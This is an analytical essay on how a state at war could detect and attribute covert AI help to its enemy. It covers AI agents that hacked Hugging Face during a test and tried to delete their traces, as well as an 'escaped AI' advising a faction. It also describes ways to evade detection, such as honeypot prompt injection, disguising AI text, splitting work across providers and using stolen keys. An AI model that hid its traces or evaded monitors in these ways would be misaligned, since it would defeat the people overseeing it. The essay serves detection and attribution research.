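OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the two companies were slow to realise they were investigating the same event. On 17 July, the day after the public notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged strange activity inside OpenAI, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline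 of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

The server's name gave the victim a clue that pointed to OpenAI, but on its own it would have been ambiguous, because the intruder might have broken into OpenAI too, or planted the name to mislead investigators. The case for OpenAI's involvement became strong once the two companies could compare evidence. Blue is unlikely to write to Red asking it to cancel stolen passwords. Five days is therefore close to a best case, in which the owner examined its own systems and then admitted what it had found.

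OpenAI itself was slow to understand what its agents were doing. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced this to the hacking test and decided the test could continue. If Hugging Face had accused the company on 16 July, OpenAI might have denied it in good faith. Blue's government might do the same if accused.

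Researchers outside the original investigation found more evidence. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described how they had collected links that the agents left on a public web service and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from them. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings, but it hadn't known about the list of links, which had been public for over two months. The agents had also tried to delete some of their traces. The case is mildly encouraging for factions at war, because an agent that works through public services leaves evidence that neutral researchers can find, even if both governments say nothing.

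### Why agents are hard to recognise

Mittelsteadt and colleagues had published their report in May, two months before the intrusion. They argue that anyone defending a network against AI agents must be able to answer six questions:

- Which activity comes from an agent, and which from a person directing the work?
- Is the agent staying within the limits that its owner authorised?
- Is its behaviour malicious?
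- What methods, models and other components does the attack use?
- Is the incident isolated or part of a campaign?
- Who is responsible, and on whose authority is the agent acting?

Red needs most of these answers too, but the list has no question about whether the system's aims have been shown to be safe. A network defender has little reason to ask, because a trustworthy model does just as much damage when a hostile operator directs it. Red would have to check the pledge's approved list for that.

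Hugging Face's experience suggests that a victim can tell within days whether it is dealing with agents or people, and can make some progress on identifying their methods. Hugging Face did not know on whose authority the agents had acted until OpenAI supplied an answer.

The report gives three reasons why detection is hard. Agents can vary their behaviour, so no pattern recurs often enough for defenders to learn it. Much of today's security software compares activity with known attacks or with a network's normal traffic. An agent can write new code for each step, keep its activity just below the level that triggers an alarm, and blend in with the legitimate AI agents that organisations now use to run their networks. Human hackers have often been easier to follow because they reuse their work. Shared code, for example, exposed the links between Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of malware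 that had seemed independent.

An attacker can also spread the work across several models and companies, so that each provider sees only harmless-looking fragments. In an experiment the report cites, researchers divided the writing of malicious code between Claude 3 Opus and a weaker open-weight model, Llama 70B. The combination succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models worked separately. In 2025, Anthropic uncovered a Chinese campaign it named GTG-1002, partly because the attackers ran it through Anthropic's own service. A more careful attacker wouldn't let one company see so much of the operation.

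The last difficulty is the volume of attacks. Security teams save careful investigation for sophisticated attacks, which used to be rare because skilled people were scarce. Agents could launch sophisticated attacks on many organisations at once, more than defenders can investigate. But the volume can also help Red detect AI use. If Red's intelligence service believes that Blue has 200 capable hackers, and 3,000 Red networks suffer tailored intrusions in one week, then Blue has had help. This inference requires the estimate of 200 to be roughly right, and the help could have come from hired criminals or an ally's hackers instead of AI.

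The paper describes knowledge of the signatures, behaviour and strategic patterns of these agents as "almost entirely lacking", though it cites early research suggesting that some signatures exist. Red therefore has no reliable estimate of the false alarm rate for any of the signs above. If an intruder recovers from errors unusually quickly, for example, Red does not know how often a good human team with good scripts would do the same.

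The July intrusion supports some of these worries more than others. The agents spread their work across many public services, and the defenders struggled with the volume. But the agents were not especially stealthy, and they failed thousands of times on a network that was recording them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues draw on modelling work which found that even modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, because every failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. If Red has an independent 1% chance of spotting each of 100 failed attempts, it will catch the intruder about 63% of the time. With a 2% chance, it will do so about 87% of the time. However, recognising an intruder as an AI is harder than noticing it, and a state could probably reduce the number of failures by ordering its agent to avoid attention.

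### Decoys that attract agents

Red can also set up honeypots, which are decoy computers that look vulnerable but have no legitimate users, so anyone who breaks into one is suspect. Defenders have used honeypots against human hackers for decades. They adapt them to detect AI agents by adding something that a language model will react to but a script or a person will not.

Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, built an early honeypot for detecting AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes its deliberately vulnerable servers, which hide instructions for language models in the text they return to visitors. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a model reads instructions and data as the same stream of text and may obey instructions it finds in the data. A script ignores them because it isn't programmed to respond. A person might follow them out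 of curiosity, so Reworr also measured response times, which are much shorter for a model than for someone who has to read and type.

In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which Reworr classed eight, or about one in a million, as potential AI agents. At that rate, even a test that wrongly flagged only one ordinary attack in a million would have produced about as many false alarms as there were potential agents. The result is a useful record of how rare such agents were in 2024, but it is out of date after the Hugging Face intrusion and the spread of Artex. More recent counts would help Red a good deal, but in May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues were still urging the operators of existing honeypots to start collecting data on agents.

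Newer work focuses on what to do with an agent once it arrives. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a November paper on identifying the models behind attacks, reviews several designs. AgentSnare adds fake files and services tailored to what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives it a series of false responses that build on one another. Both keep the agent busy and away from the real target, but neither identifies the model behind it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring the attacker into an isolated copy of the system. A defender who can keep an agent occupied for hours gets a long record of how it behaves, which is what researchers studying agent signatures most need.

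Other designs strike back. *Say Shibboleth* describes decoys that lead an agent to compromise its operator's machine, or that plant files which run code there. This could give Red evidence from inside Blue's network, but it could also harm a third party, because the machine that attacks Red may belong to somebody else. The outside base in the July intrusion was running code for an uninvolved customer of the cloud company Modal, and a decoy that struck back would have hit that customer.

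Agents can also learn to recognise traps. Spammers were detecting honeypots in 2004, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models. It describes Beekeeper, an AI system that judges how realistic a decoy is. Beekeeper's developers found that trying to download and use a file often exposes a decoy. The survey concludes that attackers with language models could identify decoys automatically. *Say Shibboleth* cites a study in which attacking agents skipped any machine they suspected was a decoy. Researchers have begun to test for this. *Honeyval* (2026) tests decoys against hacking agents, including two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and lets the agents report a suspected decoy and leave.

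Palisade's servers sat on the open internet, where anyone scanning it could find them. Blue's hackers would more likely target Red's transport ministry directly, so Red would have to put decoys inside the ministry's network, such as a false database of fuel depots. If an intruder opened the database and, within two seconds, obeyed an instruction hidden in it, Red would have good evidence that a language model was reading the file. Red would not know whether the model was running the operation or only summarising files for a human hacker. If Blue then shelled an empty field that the database listed as a depot, Red would also have good evidence that Blue had sent the intruder.

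### An agent with a person in front of it

A government that knows about these methods can make its agent look human. Blue's agent might run on an isolated machine and only suggest commands, which an officer would read and type into a different computer. The traces on Red's network would then be those of a human hacker, because the officer typed the commands.

| Sign | How Blue could hide it | What Blue would give up |
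|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery from errors | The officer types each new attempt after a pause | Most of the agent's speed |
| Many different actions at once | Each officer works on one target | Tailored attacks on hundreds of networks in one night |
| Activity without breaks | Officers keep regular hours | Up to two-thirds of each day |
| Code written afresh | Officers reuse familiar tools | Some protection from security software that knows those tools |
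| Characteristic errors | Programmers check and rewrite the code | The programmers' time |
| Calls to a model | The model runs on Blue's own machines | Very little |
| Obeying a decoy's instructions | The officer ignores them | Very little |

The labour Blue needs depends on the size of the operation. If an officer needed one minute to read and enter each command, the 17,600 actions of the July intrusion would take about 293 hours, or 37 eight-hour working days. The agents took four and a half days. Ten officers could in theory match that if they could divide the work, but all ten would know where the commands came from, and any of them might defect or talk. A campaign against 500 networks would need thousands of officers, and a faction with that many skilled people would have less need of the AI.

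A small operation loses much less by hiding an AI's speed. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 in which one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers and quickly improve attacks, while personally directing every stage. That operator didn't hide the AI's speed, but the case shows how much one person can achieve with an AI's help without handing over control.

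To track the fuel depots, Blue needs only one set of files. An officer could reach those files by entering the agent's suggestions over several weeks, then log in each morning to see which depots had moved. Red might detect the intrusion, but it couldn't tell from the traces whether the officer had used an agent or was a talented hacker working alone.

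## Recognising AI advice in documents, intelligence work and strategy

An officer who types in an AI's commands still leaves traces on Red's network. But if the AI only suggests to Blue's chief of staff which week to attack, it has no contact with Red's systems. A person decides whether to follow the advice and gives the orders, so Red sees only a decision or, occasionally, a document.

Help with intelligence work is even harder for Red to observe. Suppose Blue's analysts give the AI ten thousand intercepted Red messages and ask where the fuel is going. The analysts put the answer in an internal report, an officer turns the report into a target list, and Red sees only the resulting shelling. Red may still obtain a document by capturing a headquarters, intercepting an order or receiving a defector, and Blue publishes some texts itself, such as communiqués and diplomatic notes.

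### Signs of AI in a text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into a model's output. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar et al., 2023) describes a popular design. Before the model picks each word, a secret random procedure, seeded by the previous word, puts part of the vocabulary on a "green" list, and the model favours those words. Anyone who knows the procedure can repeat it and count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7, so a text of that length with 140 is almost certainly watermarked.

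Watermarking helps Red very little, because the provider has to add the watermark and an AI running on its own servers has no reason to. Watermarks can also be removed. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model reword watermarked passages several times, the share detected fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false alarm rate. They also showed that someone who queries a watermarked model often enough can learn the pattern and write text that the detector attributes to the model. A third party that wanted the pledge to collapse could forge a Blue order this way.

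Statistical detectors work without the AI provider's help. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI writing tends to use more predictable words than human writing. Others, including the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero, are models trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

Excess-vocabulary methods look for words that have suddenly become more common across a large collection of texts, and use the increase to estimate how many of the texts had AI help. They don't try to classify individual texts.

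### Estimating AI use across many documents

The best-known study of this kind is *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025). It covers 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024. For each word, the researchers extended the trend from 2021 and 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot, to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing the more common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that at least 5.2% of all abstracts were written or edited with a language model.

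Sets of words gave a higher minimum. It was 13.6% with 291 rarer words and 13.4% with ten common ones, such as "crucial" and "notably", so the researchers settled on 13.5%. Vocabulary changes every year, but the words that surged in earlier years mostly named subjects, such as Ebola or the pandemic. Almost all the words that surged in 2024 were stylistic, which is hard to explain without AI.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned this minimum into an estimate. Let β be the share of papers written with AI help, h the share of unaided papers that contain a marker word, and a the share of aided papers that do. The share of all papers containing the word is then

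q = (1 − β)h + βa.

The share of abstracts that had AI help, β, can be estimated from q, the share that contain a given word, h, the share predicted to contain it without AI help, and a, the share of AI-aided abstracts that contain it. Nobody can observe a directly, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against a predicted 33%, so at least 17/67, or 25%, had AI help. If the researchers choose a set of words so that nearly every aided abstract contains at least one, a is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations, the error was under two percentage points. The researchers estimated that 89% of full papers from December 2025 had AI help.

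The same figures show why the method can't detect AI use in a single paper. A third of abstracts would have contained "these" without any AI, so about two-thirds of the abstracts that contain the word would have contained it anyway. Kobak and colleagues say that their analysis cannot identify individual abstracts written with AI.

AI writing is common well beyond science. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to estimate what share of a whole collection of texts AI wrote or substantially changed. It covered January 2022 to September 2024 and included 687,241 consumer complaints about financial firms and 15,919 United Nations press releases. By the end of the period, the share was about 18% in the complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in the UN releases. It was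 just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements, which the study could follow only to October 2023.

They also tested the method on mixtures whose composition they knew. It estimated 1.8% for complaints with no AI text and 26.5% for complaints that were one-quarter AI. Errors of two or three points matter little when the estimate is 18%, but they would hide a small amount of AI use. They regard their figures as minimums because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited.

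Red could apply such a method to Blue's army if it had enough documents. Suppose it has intercepted 20,000 routine Blue orders, half from before the escaped AI made its offer and half from after, and the estimated AI share rises from 5% to 25%. Red would know that Blue's staff now use AI to write orders, but that is a breach only under an activity ban that covers such work. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that people may start to copy the style of AI writing, so some of the rise might not come from AI use. They also note that others deliberately avoid words typical of AI writing.

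### Judging one document

Testing a single captured order would be more useful to Red than an average across many documents, if detectors were reliable on single documents. Sadasivan and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to doubt that they are. Their result depends on the total variation distance between human and AI writing, here called d. For any set of texts, human writing and AI writing each have some probability of falling in that set, and d is the largest possible difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if humans and the AI are equally likely to produce every text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

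The share of AI texts that a detector catches cannot exceed its false alarm rate plus d. If d is 0.1 and Red accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, Red can catch at most 11%. Sadasivan and colleagues express the limit as a cap on the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. The cap is 1/2 + d − d²/2, which is just under 60% when d is 0.1, compared with 50% for guessing. They expected d to shrink as models learned to write more like people.

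Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accepted the formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) but thought the conclusion too pessimistic, because a checker often has more than one text. If every text comes independently from the same source, the distance between the two possible sources, measured over the whole collection, approaches 1 exponentially as the collection grows. The number of texts needed grows roughly with 1/d², where d is the distance for a single text, so halving d quadruples the number. Their example is a social media account that may be a bot. Blue's chief of staff is a harder case because the proof assumes that one source wrote every text, and he might sign 300 orders but take only two from the AI.

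Neither argument shows how large d is in practice, but for unedited AI text it now looks very large. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading AI models to judge documents one at a time, with a simple prompt and no examples for comparison. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram also caught 97% and flagged no human text. By the formula above, d must be about 0.97 for texts like these. In a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero both classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without a mistake.

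A single document can therefore sometimes settle the matter, contrary to older advice. If a Blue staff officer pasted a page from the AI into an order and sent it unchanged, Red could probably tell. But the documents in the main test averaged 751 words, and shorter texts are harder to judge, so Red might learn nothing from a three-line order.

Detectors do much worse when a person and an AI share the work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when GPTZero labelled a whole essay "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results raised the false alarm rate about tenfold. Detectors can also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero classified 118 of 1,000 articles differently, and Pangram labelled 108 of those as AI while GPTZero labelled them as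 human.

A writer can easily hide the use of AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 642 published abstracts, then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a program sold for disguising AI text. Pangram and GPTZero flagged about 4% or fewer of the disguised rewrites. They had flagged between 38% and 80% of the abstracts that the model had only polished, before any disguise. A Blue officer who corrected his own plan with an approved chatbot would thus be more likely to be flagged than one who disguised a plan from the escaped AI. Karr and colleagues used an earlier version of Pangram than Desai and colleagues did, and newer detectors may be harder to fool.

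### Whose idea was it?

Blue can avoid most of these detectors by having a person rewrite the plan in their own words. Red then has to ask where the ideas came from, a question that already comes up in peacetime. In August 2026, Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller said that of course he had used AI, and the paper's opinion editor said what mattered was whether the argument was his own.

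*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which recounts the episode, describes a detector for ideas. The software first reduces a document to an outline. Each item in the outline gives the role of a passage, such as an evaluation or an account of an event, and briefly describes its content. The researchers trained the detector on such outlines of about a million web documents, reworded to remove the original phrasing, so it had to learn from what the writers chose to include.

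To test it, they gave 17 computer scientists outlines of AI-written stories. The scientists wrote 50 stories from these outlines in person, without seeing the originals. In a separate test, AI models wrote documents from detailed outlines of human work. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged as AI.

| Source of the text | Pangram | IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan in AI words | 100% | 96% |
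| AI plan in human words | 8% | 68% |
| Human plan in AI words | 92% | 7% |

Desai and colleagues then gave stories of the same kind to general-purpose models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's ideas in 98% of them and made no mistakes on the fully human documents in the sample. Other leading models did far worse, and Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30%. Fable's result means that copying out an AI's work by hand is no longer a sure way to hide it.

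It is too early to expect the same with military plans. The writers had followed a complete AI outline, so nearly every event in their stories came from the AI. Fiction also gives an author great freedom, whereas the terrain and the number of bridges dictate much of an order to move two brigades across a river. One clue the models used was a moral stated at the end, which such an order would not contain. If Blue's staff took only the date of the offensive from the AI and planned the rest themselves, the plan would contain one AI idea among hundreds of human ones. Red would also need to obtain the plan, and it can usually observe only the attack.

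### What chess can show about decisions

Chess organisers have long had to judge from a player's decisions alone whether the player had a computer's help. Chess programs, known as engines, now play better than the world champion, and players can consult them on a phone. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

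Kenneth Regan, an American computer scientist, developed the standard test, which the international chess federation FIDE uses. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) explains how it works. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each position. If one is far better than the rest, most players will find it, but if several are nearly equal, even a champion may not play the engine's top move. Using data from millions of games, Regan's model estimates the probability that a player of a given strength will play the engine's top move in each position. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of moves on which an honest player would be expected to match the engine.

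The test then measures how far the actual number exceeds the expected one, in standard deviations. If r is the probability of a match in each position and M the actual number of matches, the score is

z = (M − Σr) / √Σr(1 − r).

In practice a score of around 4 raises a flag. An honest player would reach that by luck about once in 30,000 tests, so an organiser who tests 100,000 honest players should still expect about three false alarms.

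The test can detect frequent cheating but can miss occasional cheating. As a simplified example, suppose an honest player matches the engine in half of all decisions. Over 100 decisions, the average is 50 matches, with a standard deviation of 5. A player who takes 40 of those decisions from the engine matches it in all 40 instead of an expected 20. The extra 20 matches are 4 standard deviations, enough to be flagged. Taking only three decisions from the engine adds an average of 1.5 matches, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is too little to detect.

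More data would help, but only slowly, as the last column shows.

| Decisions taken from the engine, per 100 | Extra matches | Standard deviations | Decisions needed to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 400 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | about 17,800 |

Three well-chosen decisions can help a cheat a great deal. Keren had two copies of a chess engine play each other at the level of a modest club player, while a far stronger engine monitored the game and occasionally chose a move for White. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half, White averaged 0.515 without help. One well-timed move raised that to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. Five moves at random moments raised it only to 0.585, so most of the benefit comes from timing. Players at this level make many mistakes, so one good move would probably help a grandmaster less.

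Well-timed engine moves are somewhat easier to detect than the table suggests, because the player would seldom have found them unaided. But a cheat can play slightly worse elsewhere so that their overall play looks normal. Turk and Polson therefore propose a test that accounts for the order of moves. Honest players make more errors when a position becomes difficult, whereas a player consulting an engine may play best just after that point.

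In simulated matches of up to 60 games, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%, the test caught 98% of blatant cheats, 46% of moderate ones and almost none of the subtle ones. The simulated cheats always improved one move after a position became difficult, which is the pattern the test is designed to detect, so real cheats may be harder to catch.

### What a war doesn't provide

Regan's test works because an engine can determine the best move, or one very close to it, from a board that everyone can see. No program can do that for a war. Red could ask its own AI what it would have done in Blue's place, but Red doesn't know what Blue knew at the time, and the escaped AI might have advised something else. Even if Red's AI suggested the same plan Blue used, the plan might have been good enough for a competent general to think of it without AI.

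War also produces too few comparable decisions. A chess player may leave thousands of recorded games, all played under the same rules. Suppose Blue makes 12 major decisions in a campaign, and an honest staff would match the AI in half of them. The expected number of matches is six, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Even if all 12 matched, the result would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number, below the level at which a chess official would normally act.

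A chess player's rating shows how strong he was before he was suspected of cheating. But Blue's new chief of staff may never have commanded a campaign, and his predecessor's record is little evidence of his ability. Armies also improve during a war without covert AI help.

Statistics are more useful for small decisions that Blue makes often. Suppose Blue used to hit one in five of Red's fuel depots within a day of a move, and this spring it hit 30 out of 50. At the old rate Red would expect 10 hits, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so 30 is about 7 standard deviations too high, which luck can't explain. In chess, ruling out luck leaves few innocent explanations, but Red would still have to consider a spy in the transport ministry, better drones or a broken cipher, as well as help from the AI. Red could tell from the numbers that something had changed and when, and could then check whether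 the date fell soon after the AI's offer.

### How Britain hid Ultra

Blue can also give its successes an obvious cause, as Britain did for years in the Second World War. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read much of the radio traffic Germany enciphered on Enigma machines, and the intelligence they produced was known as Ultra. Germany would have changed its ciphers if it had found out, so commanders who received Ultra were supposed to act on it only if the enemy could put the result down to something else.

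In the Mediterranean, decrypted German and Italian messages revealed when supply convoys would sail for North Africa and by what route. Before attacking, the British would fly an aircraft where the convoy's crews could see it. The crews reported being spotted, which explained the attack. Once, the British had no time to do this before sinking ships from Naples. According to a widely told story, they then radioed congratulations to an imaginary spy in Naples, in a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

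Britain also gave up some opportunities. In the early summer of 1941 the Admiralty knew where to find a group of German supply ships in the Atlantic, and it left two alone so that the losses wouldn't look too complete. British warships came across both by chance, and Germany lost them anyway. Historians reject the more famous story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect Ultra.

After many losses at sea, the German navy investigated whether Enigma was secure. It did so in 1941 and several times afterwards, often because Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the Allies were reading his signals. The service responsible for the cipher did much of the checking, and the inquiries kept concluding that Enigma was secure. The investigators knew how many settings the machine had and believed that nobody could search them quickly enough to be useful. They could also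 find another explanation for almost every loss. A review in early 1943 attributed all but a few doubtful cases to radar, sightings and radio direction-finding. German codebreakers were reading some British naval signals at the time and found no proof in them that Enigma was broken.

These conclusions were wrong but understandable, because Allied radar and direction-finding did locate many U-boats. Red would face the same difficulty if it examined Blue's successes one at a time, since each could have an innocent explanation.

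Red could move its depots more often and change its ciphers without deciding whether Blue had cheated. Germany took a similar precaution in February 1942, without proof that Enigma had been broken, when its navy gave the Atlantic U-boats a version with a fourth rotor. The change shut out Bletchley Park for about ten months.

Hiding a source reduces its value. The cover flights used aircraft that Britain needed elsewhere and gave convoys some warning, and Britain lost an advantage each time it spared a target. These losses were bearable, since Ultra remained one of the Allies' most valuable sources until the end of the war. How much Blue would lose by hiding AI help depends on the kind of help. If Blue flies a drone over each depot before shelling it, Red may shoot the drone down or move the fuel in time, and on days when drones can't fly, Blue has to hold its fire or risk suspicion. Blue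 needs no such cover for AI advice on when to launch its offensive, because any general could have chosen the same week.

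## Identifying which AI system helped and who authorised it

Suppose a major on Blue's planning staff defects and tells Red that "the machine" chose the week of the offensive. The machine might have been an approved chatbot, so Red has to identify the model to show that Blue broke the pledge. To decide how to respond, Red also needs to know who was running the model and whether Blue's leaders authorised its use.

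| Step | Useful evidence | Who is likely to have it | How it could mislead Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the model | Usage records, captured model files, patterns in text or network traffic | A provider, or whoever captures the machine | One model can imitate another |
| Naming the operator | Account details, payments, what users reveal about themselves | A provider, a bank or an intelligence service | Thieves use other people's accounts |
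| Showing that leaders approved | Orders, budgets, minutes, intercepted conversations | Blue's government, defectors and Red's spies | A subordinate may claim approval he never had |

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty at three levels, and rejects the idea that it either succeeds or fails. Technical investigators work out how an attack happened. Operational analysts work out its design and what kind of attacker was behind it. At the strategic level, officials judge who was responsible and why. Physical or digital traces can often settle a technical question, but a judgement about responsibility depends more on assumptions, so uncertainty tends to grow as the inquiry moves from technical to political questions.

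Uncertainty can grow quickly when an accusation depends on several findings. Suppose Red's analysts are 90% sure that the escaped AI wrote the plan. They are 80% sure that, if it did, Blue's general staff was using it, and 60% sure that, if both are true, the cabinet approved. The chance that the whole accusation is correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%. Ministers who heard only the first figure would badly overestimate the strength of the case against Blue's leaders.

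Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that investigators have attributed much of the significant hacking, though the work remains tedious. But hacking leaves traces that AI advice doesn't.

### What a provider can see

A model's provider can see much more of an attack than the victim can. The best-documented early example is the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful, with the AI doing 80–90% of the tactical work.

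Each victim could examine only its own network, but Anthropic could see one group attacking all the targets and could read the group's instructions to the AI. The hackers had posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests, and had split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. At its busiest, the AI performed several operations a second. It also took in far more data than it wrote out, so Anthropic concluded that it was analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to a person.

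The records even showed when people intervened. In one sequence, the AI spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords on sensitive systems and decided which data to take. Anthropic's shorter announcement of the case estimated perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign.

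If Red and Blue had agreed a human-decision rule, records like these would be nearly ideal evidence, because they would show whether anyone approved each important step. They would not show the approver's rank or whether a minister had told him to go ahead.

Outsiders also have to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. The company didn't publish network addresses or code samples from the campaign, or its evidence that a state was behind it. Withholding this may have protected its methods, but a government that wanted to accuse China would need to see the evidence or repeat the investigation.

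### From an account to a government

More recent cases suggest that account records can often identify an institution or firm, but less often establish who commissioned the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they don't show how often such investigations succeed.

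Some users identify themselves. Users in three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude. Blue's officers might well do the same, because an AI can't give useful military advice without some information about the army it is advising.

The sponsor is harder to identify. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had commissioned the articles. In an operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, it found an approval committee and references to a contract, but could not verify how much control the group's leadership had. It was more confident in linking an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A planning file in that case named senior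 officials as the intended recipients. Such a file is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the officials authorised the operation, because people sometimes write reports for officials who did not request them.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two groups of users. One group uploaded its own work reports, and OpenAI concluded that its members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other group used terms typical of people connected with China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution employed its members.

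### When provider records fail

Red's biggest difficulty is that the escaped AI has no provider, so no company keeps a log of what Blue asks it.

If Blue runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider will have records of its use. Anthropic banned a Chinese defence researcher who had used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets and then connected it to a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic could trace only the work done with Claude. OpenAI noted in June that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models on local machines.

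A faction can also divide the work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same operators may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that used ChatGPT for some of its content and other companies' tools for its videos. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A provider looking at one account in such a pool may also see several people's requests mixed together.

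Sometimes the records point to the wrong person. Software usually accesses a commercial model with an API key, which works much like a password. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. If someone stole a key from Blue's transport ministry and used it to attack Red, the provider's first check would lead to Blue.

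Users can also be wrong about which model they are using. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold what it described as cheap access to Claude while secretly sending customers' requests to a different model. A Blue unit that bought access through such a reseller could sincerely believe it was using a system on the approved list.

Even complete records are only as credible as the company that holds them. A Blue company will probably not give Red evidence against the Blue government, and may be legally unable to. A Red company would cooperate, but neutral states might suspect it of inventing the evidence. Commercial interests can also make a company less credible. OpenAI, for example, was investigating its own critics when it linked one of the two Chinese campaigns in its June report to accounts that were spreading false claims about OpenAI.

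A provider in a neutral country would be more believable. It could also send the neutral embassy a hash of its usage log every night, like those Mittelsteadt proposed for weapons software, to reveal any later change to the log. This wouldn't catch a provider that falsified entries before it calculated the hash. It also wouldn't help if the customer had arranged for the provider to keep no record of its requests, as some customers do.

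### Fingerprinting a model

Without usage records, Red can try model fingerprinting, which means looking for features that distinguish one model's work from another's. This is harder than detecting AI use in general. For instance, Google was highly confident that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a flaw in a popular administration tool. Their script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe they had used its own model, Gemini, but it could not name the model they had used.

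One approach is to identify the agent from its network traffic. Encryption hides the content of a message, but an eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of the packets. An agent that searches the web produces one burst of traffic as it retrieves pages and another as it summarises them, while an agent that draws a diagram may pause for a long time partway through. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) describes AgentPrint, a program trained to recognise 50 agents from such patterns.

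The researchers measured AgentPrint's success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of an agent's traffic and seldom mistakes other traffic for it. AgentPrint scored 0.866 on familiar agents, and its median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included unfamiliar ones. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers wrote prompts to bring out each agent's characteristic behaviour. AgentPrint also identifies the agent rather than the underlying model, and two different agents may run on the same model.

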